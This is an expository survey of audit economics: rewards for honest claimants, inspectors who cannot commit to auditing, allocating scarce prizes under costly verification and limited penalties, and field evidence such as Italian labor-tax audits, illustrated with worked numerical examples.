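Payments to people who pass an audit are uncommon, though discounts for confession are common. Fatas, Nosenzo and colleagues, in *A Self-Funding Reward Mechanism for Tax Compliance*, suggest that governments may avoid such payments because they cost money and are politically unpopular. Mookherjee and Png's reward needn't cost the government anything overall, but in the example the money comes from honest poor people who aren't audited and so receive about 90 instead of 100. The net saving is only 0.34 per person, so a small administrative cost would cancel it.

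Fatas and colleagues raise a similar objection, that rewarding only verified honesty goes against the presumption of innocence. They answer that audits are a burden, so a payment could be fair compensation. The theory supports this answer. If an audit takes time and paperwork worth 20 to an honest poor person, that person ends up with 180, while an unaudited one has 200. Paying the audited person then reduces the risk that honest people face, as well as deterring liars. The case is therefore stronger for payments up to the value of the burden than for payments beyond it.

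Inaccurate audits would also reward some cheaters, which weakens the reward's deterrent effect but doesn't reverse it. If audits miss 15% of liars, a small reward loses about 15% of its deterrent value, because liars still give up d when they aren't audited and collect the reward only when an audit fails to catch them. It is less of a concern that people would want to be audited, because only honest people would.

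Rewards may also be missing because inspectors can't commit to their audits. *How effective is the fight against insurance fraud?* (1998), a thesis on insurers in this position, shows that their best contract pays the same amount whether or not they audit the claim.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether rewards would work. Henderson (2024), in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, let 815 people online earn more by misreporting what was in effect a coin flip. Without audits, 24% cheated. A 10% chance of an audit with a $1 punishment for cheating reduced this to 10%. With a 10% chance of a $1 reward for honesty, which changed the average payoffs by the same amount, 34% cheated, though chance could explain the increase over the group without audits. Cheating was lowest, at 7%, with a 1% chance of an audit with a $10 reward for honesty and a $1 punishment for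 cheating. The stakes were too small for risk aversion to matter much, so people must have responded to rewards and punishments in ways the theory leaves out.

Small rewards also failed to raise average tax compliance in two other experiments, although they changed who complied. In *What Goes Around Comes Around?*, Kastlunger, Muehlbacher and colleagues (2011) found that rewards pushed their 86 participants toward either complete honesty or complete evasion. In *Rewarding Honest Taxpayers*, Satterthwaite ran 60 rounds with about 400 Americans. When audits were random, token rewards made participants 89% more likely to report everything in every round.

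Fatas and colleagues tested larger rewards, funded by the fines on cheaters. Students in groups of nine chose whether to keep £10 or pay it as a tax, and the experimenters audited three of the nine. When the tax benefited the group, sharing the fines among audited honest students raised compliance by about 11 percentage points compared with sharing them among everyone not caught cheating. When the tax benefited nobody, the reward made no difference. Students also expected higher compliance from the others under the reward, which may account for part of the effect.

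Paying rewards out of fines requires no new money, but it only works while some people cheat. Under the rules that Mookherjee and Png study, everyone is honest and there are no fines to share, so the reward has to come from the honest people whom the inspector didn't audit.

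## Inspectors who cannot commit to auditing

An inspector who can't commit to the rules in the last two sections will skip the audits, because under those rules everyone is honest and there are no lies to catch. Claimants who expect this will lie, which makes audits worth paying for again.

Inspectors often have no way to commit to an audit rule. *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Khalil, 1991) gives the example of an employer who checks on a sales representative by calling customers. The employment contract typically doesn't specify how likely these calls are. Even a written promise would be hard to enforce because, as Pollrich (2017) points out in *Mediated audits*, outsiders can't easily tell whether an inspector is following a random rule or how carefully the inspector looks. Training can create the same commitment problem for an AI auditor if each check carries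 some penalty and only the errors it finds earn a reward.

### The inspection game

Suppose again that 600 people are eligible for a benefit of 100 and 400 are not. A caught liar repays the 100 and pays a fine of 300, so the penalty is 400. An audit now costs 20. The fine goes to the treasury, so the office recovers only 100 from each liar it catches.

If nobody lies, the office saves money by not auditing. If it never audits, all 400 ineligible people claim. Then 40% of claims are false, an average audit recovers 40, and the office would do better to audit every claim. But if it audits every claim, nobody lies. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In its only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behavior, the office audits some claims and some ineligible people lie.

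Let f be the share of claims that are false, c the cost of an audit, and R the amount the office gains by catching a liar. An audit brings in fR on average. The office is willing to audit some claims and skip others only if this equals the cost, so

**f = c/R.**

Ineligible people will divide between lying and honesty only if both are equally good for them, which gives the familiar audit rate

**p = g/S.**

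In the example, the office audits 25% of claims and 20% of claims are false, so 150 of the 400 ineligible people claim, alongside the 600 eligible ones. The office spends 3,750 on audits and recovers the same amount, but it loses the 15,000 it paid out on false claims. An office that could commit to the same 25% rate would deter all false claims and spend only 3,000 on audits, so being unable to commit costs this office 12,000.

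The lying rate depends on the office's costs and gains, while the audit rate depends on the claimants' costs and gains. Doubling the penalty to 800 therefore halves the audit rate to 12.5% but leaves 20% of claims false. The office still loses 15,000, whereas if it could commit to an audit rate, the larger penalty would have halved its loss to 1,500.

Costlier audits have the opposite effect. If an audit costs 30 instead of 20, the office still audits a quarter of claims, but the share of claims that are false rises to 30%. Because more people claim, the number of audits rises from about 188 to 214.

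Sometimes the office never audits. If only 100 people were ineligible, false claims could make up at most 14% of the total, less than the 20% at which audits pay for themselves. All 100 would then lie, however large the penalty.

### When the inspector keeps the fine

If the office keeps the fine, catching a liar brings in the whole penalty, so R equals S. The table compares the two arrangements.

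| Penalty | Who gets the fine | Audit rate | False claims as a share of all claims | Office's loss | Loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Treasury | 25% | 20% | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| 800 | Treasury | 12.5% | 20% | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| 400 | Office | 25% | 5% | 3,158 | 3,000 |
| 800 | Office | 12.5% | 2.5% | 1,538 | 1,500 |

An office that cannot commit to auditing but keeps the fine loses only about 5% more than one that can commit, and a larger penalty then reduces lying as well as auditing. Claimants face the same expected penalty in both cases, but they lie less because the office is willing to audit even when liars are rare. Becker's argument for rare checks and large penalties therefore still holds without commitment, provided the inspector receives the penalty.

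Fines can also give the inspector a reason to audit honest people. Suppose audits wrongly find 5% of honest claimants guilty, and the office collects 400 from each of them. Auditing an honest claimant then brings in 20 on average, so fines on honest claimants would cover the cost of the audits even if nobody lied. In a separate paper, Pollrich (2015) finds more generally that imperfect audits make an inspector who can commit to auditing worse off, but can help one who cannot by making audits worth carrying out.

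### Tax returns and procurement contracts

The commitment problem led tax researchers to change their models. In *The Tax Compliance Game*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) objected to the cutoff rule that Reinganum and Wilde had proposed in 1985 because, once the returns arrive, the authority is better off skipping the audits it announced. Taxpayers who foresee this will ignore the announcement.

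In the new model, the authority decides whom to audit after it has received the returns, and it aims to maximize revenue from taxes and fines, minus the cost of audits. Incomes are either high or low. Some taxpayers are always honest, and the rest lie when it pays. If taxpayers are indifferent to risk, the authority audits a share g/S of low-income returns, and a share c/S of those returns are false. The lower half of the table uses these formulas.

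If the authority could commit to auditing low-income returns at the same rate, nobody would lie. When it cannot commit, some lying and some auditing always remain, because only an infinite fine would eliminate them.

Oddly, the model implies that total evasion doesn't change when more taxpayers become willing to lie. In the benefit example, doubling the number of ineligible people would still leave 150 false claims when the treasury gets the fine, because any more would make it worthwhile to audit every claim. Graetz and colleagues warn against basing policy on this result, which may not hold if the authority runs out of money for audits.

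Higher taxes on the rich also reduce evasion in this model. They make lying more tempting, but they make catching liars more profitable, and the second effect is stronger. Similarly, if the benefit office keeps the fines and the benefit doubles to 200, the audit rate rises from 25% to 40% and the share of false claims falls from 5% to 4%.

Khalil studied a buyer who can choose the terms of a contract but can't commit to audits. The buyer hires a firm whose costs may be high or low, and a low-cost firm can pretend to have high costs to be paid more. A buyer who could commit to audits would order less than the efficient amount from a high-cost firm, which would make pretending less profitable, but this buyer orders more than the efficient amount.

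This is because a larger order lets the buyer recover more from a firm that lies. Suppose each unit costs the firm either 3 or 4, and the buyer pays whatever cost the firm reports. On an order of 100 units, a low-cost firm gains 100 by reporting a cost of 4. If an audit costs 20 and a buyer who catches the lie recovers the overpayment plus a fine of 100, the buyer audits 50% of high-cost reports, and 10% of all high-cost reports are false. On an order of 120 units, the audit rate rises to about 55% and the share of false reports falls to about 9%.

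This also helps explain why the buyer audits more often without commitment than with it in *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil 1997), the published version of the work. In the benefit example, the two audit rates were the same because the size of the benefit was fixed.

Other contracts change in similar ways. According to *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment*, an insurer that can't commit to audits should pay more than the damage when losses are large and, on average, less when they are small. *Project Financing when the Principal Cannot Commit* finds that entrepreneurs borrow too much and sometimes lie about their returns.

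### Reputation and delegation

An inspector who deals with the public year after year has a reason to carry out the audits it promised. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) argue in *Audits as Signals* that the commitment problem disappears for almost any real agency, because people use this year's audits to predict next year's. This works only if people can see what the agency did. A benefit office could publish how many audits it carried out, but it would be harder to show which kinds of claims it chose or how thorough the audits were.

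Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, consider a government that can commit to overall features of its audit policy, which the public can verify, but not to how it divides audits among tax returns. If the government keeps control of auditing, it generally can't do as well as it could with full commitment. It can do as well if it hands control to a manager whose pay depends on those overall features.

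Delegation helps because the manager's interests differ from the government's. Even if the government has promised a total number of audits, once the returns arrive it wants to move those audits to the returns where they would then be most useful. The manager cares about pay, which the government can design so that the manager has no reason to move the audits.

The manager also has to be honest. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, study auditors who can collude with the people they audit. If an auditor's independence is easy enough to compromise, the auditor may be useless, and even very stiff penalties for fraud don't make audits worthwhile. They conclude that this is a reason to hire independent external auditors.

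### Hiding the report from the inspector

Pollrich instead proposes giving the inspector less information. A buyer again hires a firm with high or low costs, but the firm reports its costs in confidence to a mediator. The mediator then chooses a contract, partly at random, and advises the buyer whether to audit. The buyer sees the contract but not the report.

Pollrich's 2015 version of the paper shows that the best scheme needs at most one more contract than there are cost levels. Each cost level has its own ordinary contract, which never leads to an audit. The mediator can also assign low-cost or high-cost firms to an additional contract, and then always advises an audit. Under this contract, a firm pays the buyer a penalty if the audit finds that its costs are low, even if it told the mediator the truth. The other terms compensate low-cost firms for this risk.

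The buyer follows the advice because enough of the firms with the additional contract have low costs. If an audit costs 20 and the penalty is 400, at least 5% of these firms must have low costs. If the buyer could see the reports, it would have no reason to audit firms that reported high costs, so low-cost firms could safely report high costs too. In Khalil's equilibrium, the buyer has a reason to audit because some low-cost firms lie. Under Pollrich's scheme, the mediator gives the buyer a reason to audit by mixing low-cost and high-cost firms, so all firms can be honest.

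Pollrich finds that audits are worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds a threshold, and that the random audits in Khalil's model are never the best option when mediation is possible. In the 2015 version, Pollrich suggests that a buyer could hire consultants to negotiate the contract and then advise on the audit. The scheme fails if the consultants reveal what the firm told them. Pollrich also questions how much of the advantage of delegation comes from the commitment problem, since Melumad and Mookherjee compared delegation with a government that could use only simpler contracts.

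A simpler solution works if payments can depend on whether an audit took place. Suppose the benefit office pays about 105 to claimants it doesn't audit and about 85 to those it audits and finds honest. Since an audit costs 20, the office spends about 105 either way and loses nothing by auditing honest people. An audit rate of about 26% then deters lying, and honest claimants still receive 100 on average. Pollrich credits Roland Strausz with showing that such payments remove the commitment problem entirely when audits are accurate. Pollrich's own model rules out these payments by assuming that the buyer pays before deciding whether to audit. Strausz's *Mitigating Non-Contractibility with Interim Randomization* describes a related scheme, in which the contract depends on a random signal that the parties see partway through.

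These payments are the reverse of Mookherjee and Png's reward for honest people who are audited. An inspector who had to pay such a reward would have even more reason to skip the audit.

### When claimants doubt the inspector's ability

A threat to audit may also be weak because the inspector is bad at finding lies. Kotowski and colleagues show that such an inspector can sometimes deter lying by behaving like a competent one. They assume that inspectors can commit to an audit rate, so their result does not solve the commitment problem.

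In their example, one taxpayer in five owes 11 and the others owe 5. An audit costs the tax office 2.5, and the office can collect up to 6.5 on top of the unpaid tax. A taxpayer who owes 11 but reports 5 therefore gains 6 if the office doesn't find out and loses 6.5 if it does. The penalty is the difference between these outcomes, 12.5. An office that everyone knows to be competent must audit 48% of low reports to deter lying. If taxpayers think there is a 20% chance that the office's audits never find anything, it must audit 60%. Everyone then reports honestly, even if the office is in fact incompetent.

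The bluff depends on a low cap on penalties, so raising the cap can reduce compliance. If all the high-income taxpayers lied, one low report in five would be false, and an audit by a competent office would bring in 2.5 on average (a fifth of 12.5), exactly what it costs. With a higher cap, the competent office could make more money by auditing less, letting people lie and collecting penalties from those it caught. An incompetent office can't copy this because it catches nobody. Some incompetent offices would then stop bluffing, and some taxpayers would lie.

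Kotowski and colleagues also warn against judging inspectors by how often their audits find a lie. An inspector whose audits find nothing may have deterred everyone or may be negligent. In the inspection game, the share of audits that catch a liar is c/R, which reflects the inspector's costs and gains but does not show whether the penalty is large enough.

### Measuring the cost of weak commitment in Italy

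Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012), in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, estimated how much more revenue would come in if inspectors could commit to auditing. They studied 176,230 audits, from 2000 to 2005, of employers that INPS, Italy's social security agency, had chosen to check for unpaid labor taxes.

An agency that can commit to an audit rule could use a cutoff here too, auditing only firms that report few employees, often enough to deter cheating. But auditors who are paid for catching cheaters would ignore this rule and check the firms that report just enough employees to reach the cutoff. A flat wage would give auditors no reason to work. Tying pay to the agency's overall results can motivate a single manager, but it would barely motivate individual auditors when there are many of them, because each has almost no effect on those results.

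The researchers looked for signs that INPS auditors were simply trying to catch as many cheaters as possible. Such auditors would move from types of firm where they rarely found cheating to types where they often did. The extra audits would discourage cheating there, and in equilibrium every type they audited would have the same share of cheaters. Among firms reporting ten or fewer employees, 40% of audits found unpaid tax, and this share varied little with a firm's industry or reported size, although the differences were statistically significant. Larger firms, where 54% of audits found cheating, fit the pattern less well.

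Trying to catch as many cheaters as possible may be a sensible goal for auditors. In a numerical example by Di Porto and colleagues, it raises about 3% more revenue than trying to uncover the largest amounts of evasion. Pursuing the largest amounts draws auditors toward large firms and leaves small ones freer to cheat.

The model they then fitted to the data implies that 62% of the small firms are always honest and that the others report about 83% of their true workforce. Switching to the cutoff rule, with the same number of audits, would raise total revenue by around 5%. Small firms that are willing to cheat would pay about 11% more, and larger ones less than 4% more. The gain is small because INPS already collects about 94% of what small firms owe.

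That high level of compliance is hard to explain by fines alone. A firm caught underreporting has to pay what it owes plus a third, so by the honesty condition INPS would need to audit 75% of firms to deter cheating. Its actual rate for small firms was about 2% a year. To fit the data, the model has to assume that firms act as if being caught meant losing more than six times the amount they underreport, perhaps because of legal trouble or shame. On that assumption, auditing 5.5% of the small firms below the cutoff is enough to keep them honest. The estimated gain from commitment therefore depends on a perceived penalty that nobody has measured directly. It is also a short-run estimate, because the model holds each firm's employment fixed when the audit rule changes.

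## Claims to a scarce prize when penalties are limited

Some inspectors can use neither fines nor payments. A foundation with one grant to award or a government with one hospital to build has to choose among several claimants who all want the prize and who each know better than the inspector how much good would come from giving it to them. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, note that charging for such a prize can defeat its purpose, for example when the hospital is meant to serve the poor. Without fines or payments, a liar can lose only the prize, and sometimes only part of it.

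### Checking before the award

In the model of Ben-Porath and colleagues, the inspector can pay to check a claim before awarding the prize, and a caught liar gets nothing. This penalty only cancels the gain from lying, as repayment did when the benefit office could recover its money but not impose a fine. A claimant who would have no chance without lying is therefore deterred only if the inspector is certain to check the lie.

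Suppose two applicants want a grant. The good that each would do with it is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, and a check costs 8. If the foundation believed the higher claim without checking, both applicants would claim 100, and the grant would do 50 units of good on average. If it always checked the higher claim, both would be honest, and the average would be 66.7, or 58.7 after subtracting the cost of the check.

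The foundation can do better by naming one applicant as the favorite in advance. If the other applicant claims less than 40, the favorite gets the grant without a check. Otherwise, the foundation checks the higher of the two claims and awards that applicant the grant if the claim is true. This raises the average result to 60.8, because the foundation skips the check 40% of the time. Skipping it is safe because the favorite then wins whatever they claim, so they have no reason to lie.

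At the cutoff of 40, the gain from a check equals its cost. If the other applicant's value is 40, the favorite would do 50 on average and the better of the two would do 58, and finding out which one is better costs 8.

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal rule in their model has this form or is a random choice among rules that do. In the example, the two applicants look equally good beforehand, but the favorite wins 58% of the time. The foundation could therefore choose the favorite by tossing a coin, which would be fairer and no worse for the foundation. When applicants differ, the best favorite tends to be someone who is expensive to check, whose value is likely to be high, or whose value is fairly certain.

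### When a liar keeps part of the prize

The inspector often learns the truth only after the award. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, by Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, considers an inspector who always discovers the winner's true value, at no cost, but can take away only a fraction of what the prize is worth. An employee hired on false claims keeps the salary earned before being fired, and a student who loses a scholarship keeps the part already spent. Another of the paper's examples is a vendor who made about $106,000 by tampering with more than 55,000 food baskets for Syria. The US Agency for International Development responded by barring the vendor from further work.

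L is the share of the prize's value that a lying winner loses, on average if the penalty is uncertain. For example, if a court upholds three in four dismissals, and an employee loses everything only when the dismissal is upheld, L is 75%.

Giving the prize to the highest claimant fails here, even though the inspector punishes every lying winner. Someone with a low value has almost no chance of winning honestly, so they gain by exaggerating even if they later lose most of the prize. Once people with low values exaggerate, those with higher values must do the same to have a chance of winning. In the end everyone makes the highest possible claim, so the inspector is in effect choosing the winner at random.

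To prevent this, the inspector has to give weak claimants something to lose. Let w be a claimant's chance of winning with an honest report, and W the best chance that any report offers. If the prize is worth v to the claimant, honesty brings wv on average, and the best lie brings W(1 − L)v. Honesty is at least as good if

**w ≥ (1 − L)W.**

This is the honesty condition in another form. Lying gains a claimant (W − w)v, and the expected penalty is WLv, because the inspector punishes only liars who win. The value v cancels out, so the inspector doesn't need to know how much anyone values the prize.

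If a liar loses 75% of the prize, the weakest claimant must have at least a quarter of the strongest claimant's chance of winning, even if giving them the prize would do harm. Suppose a quarter of the applicants for a grant would do 60 units of good with it, and the rest would do 100 units of harm. Even if the inspector gives each harmful applicant only a quarter of a good applicant's chance, a harmful applicant will win about 43% of the time, and the average result is a loss of about 9 units. The inspector should then cancel the grant, even if there are many good applicants.

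### A shortlist for many claimants

When there are enough claimants, the best rule divides them into two groups. Everyone above a cutoff z has the same chance of winning, and everyone below it has 1 − L times that chance. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk compare this to a lottery in which strong claimants hold more tickets. If f(x) is the density of claimants with value x, the best cutoff satisfies

(1 − L) ∫ (z − x) f(x) dx = ∫ (x − z) f(x) dx,

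where the first integral covers values below z and the second covers values above it. The cutoff is also the average value of the winner. Giving someone extra tickets takes chances away from everyone else in proportion to the tickets they hold, so it is worthwhile only for claimants who are better than the average winner.

For values spread evenly from 0 to 100, the formula gives z = 100/(1 + √(1 − L)). If a liar loses 75% of the prize (L = 0.75), the cutoff is 66.7. With ten applicants, each strong one should win with probability 20% and each weak one with probability 5%. A weak applicant who claimed to be strong would win with probability 20% but keep only a quarter of the prize, so lying would be worth the same as the 5% chance from reporting honestly.

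The inspector can produce these odds by shortlisting everyone who claims to be above the cutoff and a random quarter of the others, then drawing the winner by lot from the shortlist. If the shortlist is empty, the inspector draws from all the applicants. With only three applicants, this fallback draw gives weak applicants much of the chance they need, so the inspector should shortlist only about 7% of them.

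Beyond a certain number, more applicants do not help. A larger pool is more likely to contain someone outstanding, but it also makes an honest weak applicant less likely to win, so the inspector has to reduce strong applicants' chances in proportion. The table shows this for a 75% loss.

| Applicants | Best procedure | Average value of the winner | Average if the inspector could see values |
|---|---|---|---|
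| 2 | Claims limited to a range | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| 3 | Shortlist | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| 10 | Shortlist | 66.7 | 90.9 |
| 100 | Shortlist | 66.7 | 99.0 |

The inspector can benefit from a larger pool of applicants when the penalty is heavier. If a liar lost 96% of the prize, the winner's value could average 83.3, but the inspector would need ten applicants. If a liar lost only 36%, the maximum average would be 55.6, and two applicants would be enough to reach it.

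Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk suggest that some seemingly arbitrary practices have the same effect as their rule. Job forum users describe personnel departments that discard every fifth application, or split the pile in two and throw away the "unlucky" half. An employer can also hire the first candidate who meets the standard, and choose at random if nobody has met it by the closing date. The forum stories don't show that employers are trying to encourage honesty, since discarding applications also saves time.

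The inspector must commit to the procedure in advance. After receiving honest reports, the inspector knows which people on the shortlist are weak and would rather leave them out of the draw. If applicants expect this, the weak ones will lie.

### A restricted range for few claimants

With few claimants, the inspector can distinguish more finely between them without making those with low values too unlikely to win. The best procedure is then to accept only claims within a set range and give the prize to the highest, breaking ties by lot. People whose true value is above the range claim its upper limit, and those whose true value is below it claim its lower limit. The inspector punishes a winner only if their claim exceeds both their true value and the lower limit.

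For two applicants and a 75% loss, the best range runs from 44.4 to 77.8. An applicant below 44.4 has a 22.2% chance of winning, because the other must also be below 44.4 and lose the draw. Claiming 77.8 instead would raise the chance to 88.9%, but a liar would keep only a quarter of the prize, so lying and telling the truth are again equally good. Between the limits, the better applicant always wins.

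Without the upper limit, someone could claim 100 and be almost certain to win, so weak applicants would need a better chance of winning with an honest report to keep them from lying. As the number of applicants grows, the upper and lower limits move toward each other until they meet at the single cutoff of the shortlist.

### When checks also cost money

*Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments* (Li, 2017) combines the model of Ben-Porath and colleagues with that of Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk. The inspector has to pay to check the winner, and a caught liar loses only a share L of the prize. Setting L to 100% gives the first model, and making checks free gives the second.

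Suppose the weakest claimant has a chance w of winning, and a particular claim offers a chance W. If the inspector checks a share q of the winners who made this claim, lying is no better than honesty when W(1 − qL) ≤ w, or

**q ≥ (1 − w/W)/L.**

If w is 20%, W is 50% and L is 75%, the inspector must check 80% of these winners. If L were only 50%, the formula would give 120%, so even checking all of them would not deter the lie. The inspector would have to cut the strong claimants' chance to 40% or raise the weak claimants' chance to 25%.

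The best rule depends on the number of claimants. With few claimants, the inspector treats everyone below a cutoff alike and otherwise chooses the highest claimant. With more claimants, the inspector also treats everyone above a second, higher cutoff alike. According to City University of Hong Kong's *Research Snapshots*, which summarizes the version published in 2020, the two cutoffs are the same when there are many claimants. The rule is then a shortlist, and the inspector checks the winner only if they claimed to be above the cutoff.

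When checks are more expensive, the inspector treats more of the weak claimants alike, because it doesn't check the claimants in that group. This improves the prospects of the weakest, who then have less reason to lie, so the inspector can distinguish more finely among the strong. The effect of a lighter penalty is less clear. It makes lies harder to deter, which favors treating more strong claimants alike, but it also forces the inspector to check more often, which has the same effect as more expensive checks.

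Li also considers two groups of claimants, one of which tends to have higher values. The inspector should favor that group when there are few claimants and ignore the other group when there are many. Members of the higher-value group can therefore gain when more claimants arrive, even if all the newcomers are in their own group. If the groups differ only in how widely their values vary, the inspector should favor the more predictable group when there are few claimants, as in Ben-Porath and colleagues' model. When there are many, it should favor the less predictable group, which contains more of the highest-value claimants.

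### A fixed number of audits

An inspector may also have a fixed number of auditors, however valuable an extra audit would be. When a single fixed payment was at stake, such an inspector could sometimes do best by concentrating audits on one group. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, consider a prize that the inspector can divide. Each of n claimants wants as much as possible, but the inspector wants to give each one only what they need and can audit only k of them.

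In their example, a regulator gives free carbon permits to firms. Under the best rule, a firm can take a basic allowance without risking an audit. A firm that asks for more enters a pool from which the regulator draws firms to audit. An audited firm gets everything it asked for if the audit confirms its request, and nothing if the request was false. An unaudited firm in the pool gets less than it asked for.

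The basic allowance determines how much less than its request an unaudited firm receives. A liar gets nothing if audited, so its average gain is the unaudited amount times the chance of escaping an audit. The regulator sets the unaudited amount so that this average equals the basic allowance for every possible request. Suppose the allowance is 16 permits and a request for 70 has a 60% chance of an audit. The regulator can give an unaudited firm 40 permits, because a liar would get 0.4 × 40, or 16, on average. An honest firm that needs 70 gets 70 if audited and 40 otherwise, for an average of 58.

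Every lie is then equally attractive. If one lie were less attractive than the others, the regulator could audit that request less often or grant more of it without an audit. Honest firms are glad to be audited, as they were under Border and Sobel's rebates, but here the reward is what the firm should have had anyway. Brzustowski and Erlanson acknowledge that giving two equally honest firms different amounts may seem unfair, but point out that some people defend lotteries for research grants as a step toward fairness.

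The regulator sometimes leaves auditors idle, because it gains nothing by auditing firms that accept the basic allowance. With many firms, a fixed number of audits leads to the same rule as a fixed price per audit.

In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2021) study the use of a fixed number of audits when a computer program scores the claimants. Strategic classification is the study of such programs when people can change what they report to get a better score. For example, an agency that allocates housing may combine its own records with what homeless people say about their history. Without audits, the only way to remove the incentive to lie is to ignore everything people report about themselves.

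If everyone who scores above a threshold gets the benefit, the agency's best policy is to audit every report that its records show must be false, audit none that must be true, and spread its remaining audits evenly over successful reports that might be false. Every successful lie brings the same benefit, so if the agency audited some of these reports less often than others, liars would submit those.

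When only k prizes are available, a lie's value also depends on what everyone else reports, and the best policy is hard to compute. Auditing the k winners at random still guarantees honesty if

**(1 + F)B/k ≥ 1,**

where B is the number of audits and F is a fine, measured in multiples of the prize's value. With 20 housing places and 5 audits, the fine has to be three times the value of a place. Without a fine, this guarantee requires an audit of every winner. If the condition fails, the gain from lying may still be zero, but Estornell and colleagues prove that finding out can be computationally intractable even with two claimants.

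### Claimants who settle on the worst outcome

Das and colleagues study an inspector who announces an audit rate for each possible report. Each report brings a fixed payment unless an audit contradicts it. They judge an audit policy by the worst equilibrium it permits.

A lie is worth the payment it brings minus the expected penalty, and this value is the same for everyone. All liars therefore choose the most valuable lie, and anyone whose honest payment is worth less than that lies. Suppose the honest payments are 100, 200 and 300, and the penalty for a caught lie is 400. If the inspector audits 10% of claims for 200 and 20% of claims for 300, a false claim for 200 is worth 160 and a false claim for 300 is worth 220. Everyone entitled to 100 or 200 then claims 300. If the inspector raises the audit rate for claims for 300 to 35%, a false claim for 300 is also worth 160, so only the people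 entitled to 100 lie.

Their two-type example shows how bad the worst equilibrium can be. Half the claimants are entitled to 1 and the other half to 2. An honest claimant of the first type is worth 3 to the inspector before payment, and one of the second type is worth 4. Someone who falsely claims 2 is worth nothing and pays a penalty of 4 if caught. An audit costs 1, and the inspector audits a share p of the larger claims.

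If everyone is honest, the inspector gets 3 − 1 = 2 from each claimant of the first type and 4 − 2 − p from each of the second, for an average of 2 − p/2. If everyone of the first type lies, the inspector gets −2 + 4p − p from each of them, and the average falls to p. As in the benefit claim, claimants gain by lying if p is below 25%.

| Audit rate for the larger claim | What claimants do | Inspector's average gain |
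|---|---|---|
| 20% | All of the first type lie | 0.20 |
| 25% | Either, but the worst case is that they lie | 0.25 |
| 26% | All are honest | 1.87 |
| 30% | All are honest | 1.85 |
| 100% | All are honest | 1.50 |

The gain approaches 1.875 as the rate falls toward 25%, but there is no exact best rate. In practice, this matters less than the difference between setting the rate too high and setting it too low. A rate five points too high reduces the inspector's gain by about 0.02, while a rate five points too low reduces it by about 1.67.

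Auditing enough to keep claimants honest is not always worthwhile. In simulations with three types of claimant, Das and colleagues find that when most claimants are entitled to the largest payment, the inspector may do best to let everyone claim it.

An inspector who sees all the reports before setting the audit rates can also make the rates depend on those reports. In the two-type example, the inspector could announce an audit rate of 25% for the larger claims if half the claimants make them, and an audit of every claim otherwise. Widespread lying would then guarantee audits, so only honesty is stable, and the inspector gains exactly 1.875.

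A fixed rate just above 25% does almost as well. Das and colleagues prove that this is true in general if no single claimant can noticeably change the overall mix of reports, and if moving to a larger claim never raises the penalty by a greater proportion than the payment. Each claimant then takes the audit rates as given, so any outcome under a responsive rule is also an equilibrium when the resulting rates are fixed.

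A responsive rule is more useful when the number of audits is limited. Suppose there are 100 claimants in the two-type example. If the inspector can carry out 25 audits or fewer, everyone claiming the larger payment is an equilibrium under any rule, because the audit rate can't exceed 25%. With 26 audits available, the inspector can threaten to use them all on larger claims if too many people make them. Everyone is then honest, and the inspector needs only 12 or 13 audits for the 50 larger claims it receives. About half of its capacity goes unused, but the threat would fail without it.

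### Exclusion from later rounds

When the same people compete repeatedly, the inspector can punish a liar without taking anything back. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner who gives out a resource once per round, as when a food bank distributes donations or a nonprofit shares its computers. The planner can audit the winner afterward but can't charge a fine or revoke the award. Its only penalty is to exclude a liar from all later rounds.

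Suppose the resource is worth at most 1 to any claimant in each round. A claimant then gains at most 1 by lying, and the penalty is losing everything they could expect from later rounds, which is worth V. An audit rate of 1/V is therefore enough to deter lying.

As the last round approaches, V shrinks and the necessary audit rate rises. Suppose four claimants have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the one with the highest value wins each round. Each claimant wins a quarter of the time and gets 0.8 on average from a win, so a future round is worth 0.2. With 100 rounds left, the penalty V is 20 and the planner needs to audit 5% of winners. With 10 rounds left, it needs to audit half of them, and with fewer than 5 left, no audit rate is certain to deter lying.

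A planner who adjusts the rate in this way needs very few audits in total. In the example, the planner would carry out about 32 audits over 1,000 rounds and about 44 over 10,000, because almost all the extra rounds come early, when many rounds remain and audits are rare. With a fixed rate, the number of audits would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Some claimants will lie near the end, but the planner can exclude each of them only once, so the total loss stays limited.

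The planner in Dai and colleagues' model doesn't know how much anyone values the resource, so it estimates each claimant's future prospects from how often they have won. Claimants can distort this estimate by changing their reports. Dai and colleagues propose letting any claimant flag an estimate as wrong, which makes the planner start it again. Rivals have a reason to flag an estimate that is too high, because the planner then audits that claimant too rarely and they suffer from the resulting lies. If the estimate is too low, the planner audits too often, which gives the claimant a reason to flag it.

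With this addition, there is an equilibrium in which the total loss from misallocation is at most the square of the number of claimants, however many rounds there are. The number of audits still grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The result doesn't rule out worse equilibria, and it assumes that claimants know how their rivals' values are distributed.

The guarantee also requires a very long relationship. The rule sets the audit rate well above 1/V to allow for errors in the estimates. If four claimants each win a quarter of the time, and at least one always values the resource at 0.5 or more, a planner with an accurate estimate would audit every winner in the last 544 rounds.

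## Evidence from taxpayers, officials and offenders

The theory assumes that claimants weigh the gain from a lie against the audit rate times the penalty. Ordinary records are a poor test of this because authorities audit more where they expect more cheating, so heavily audited places can show more cheating even if audits deter it. The most reliable evidence comes from authorities that raised the audit rate for a randomly chosen group.

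### Audits of public officials

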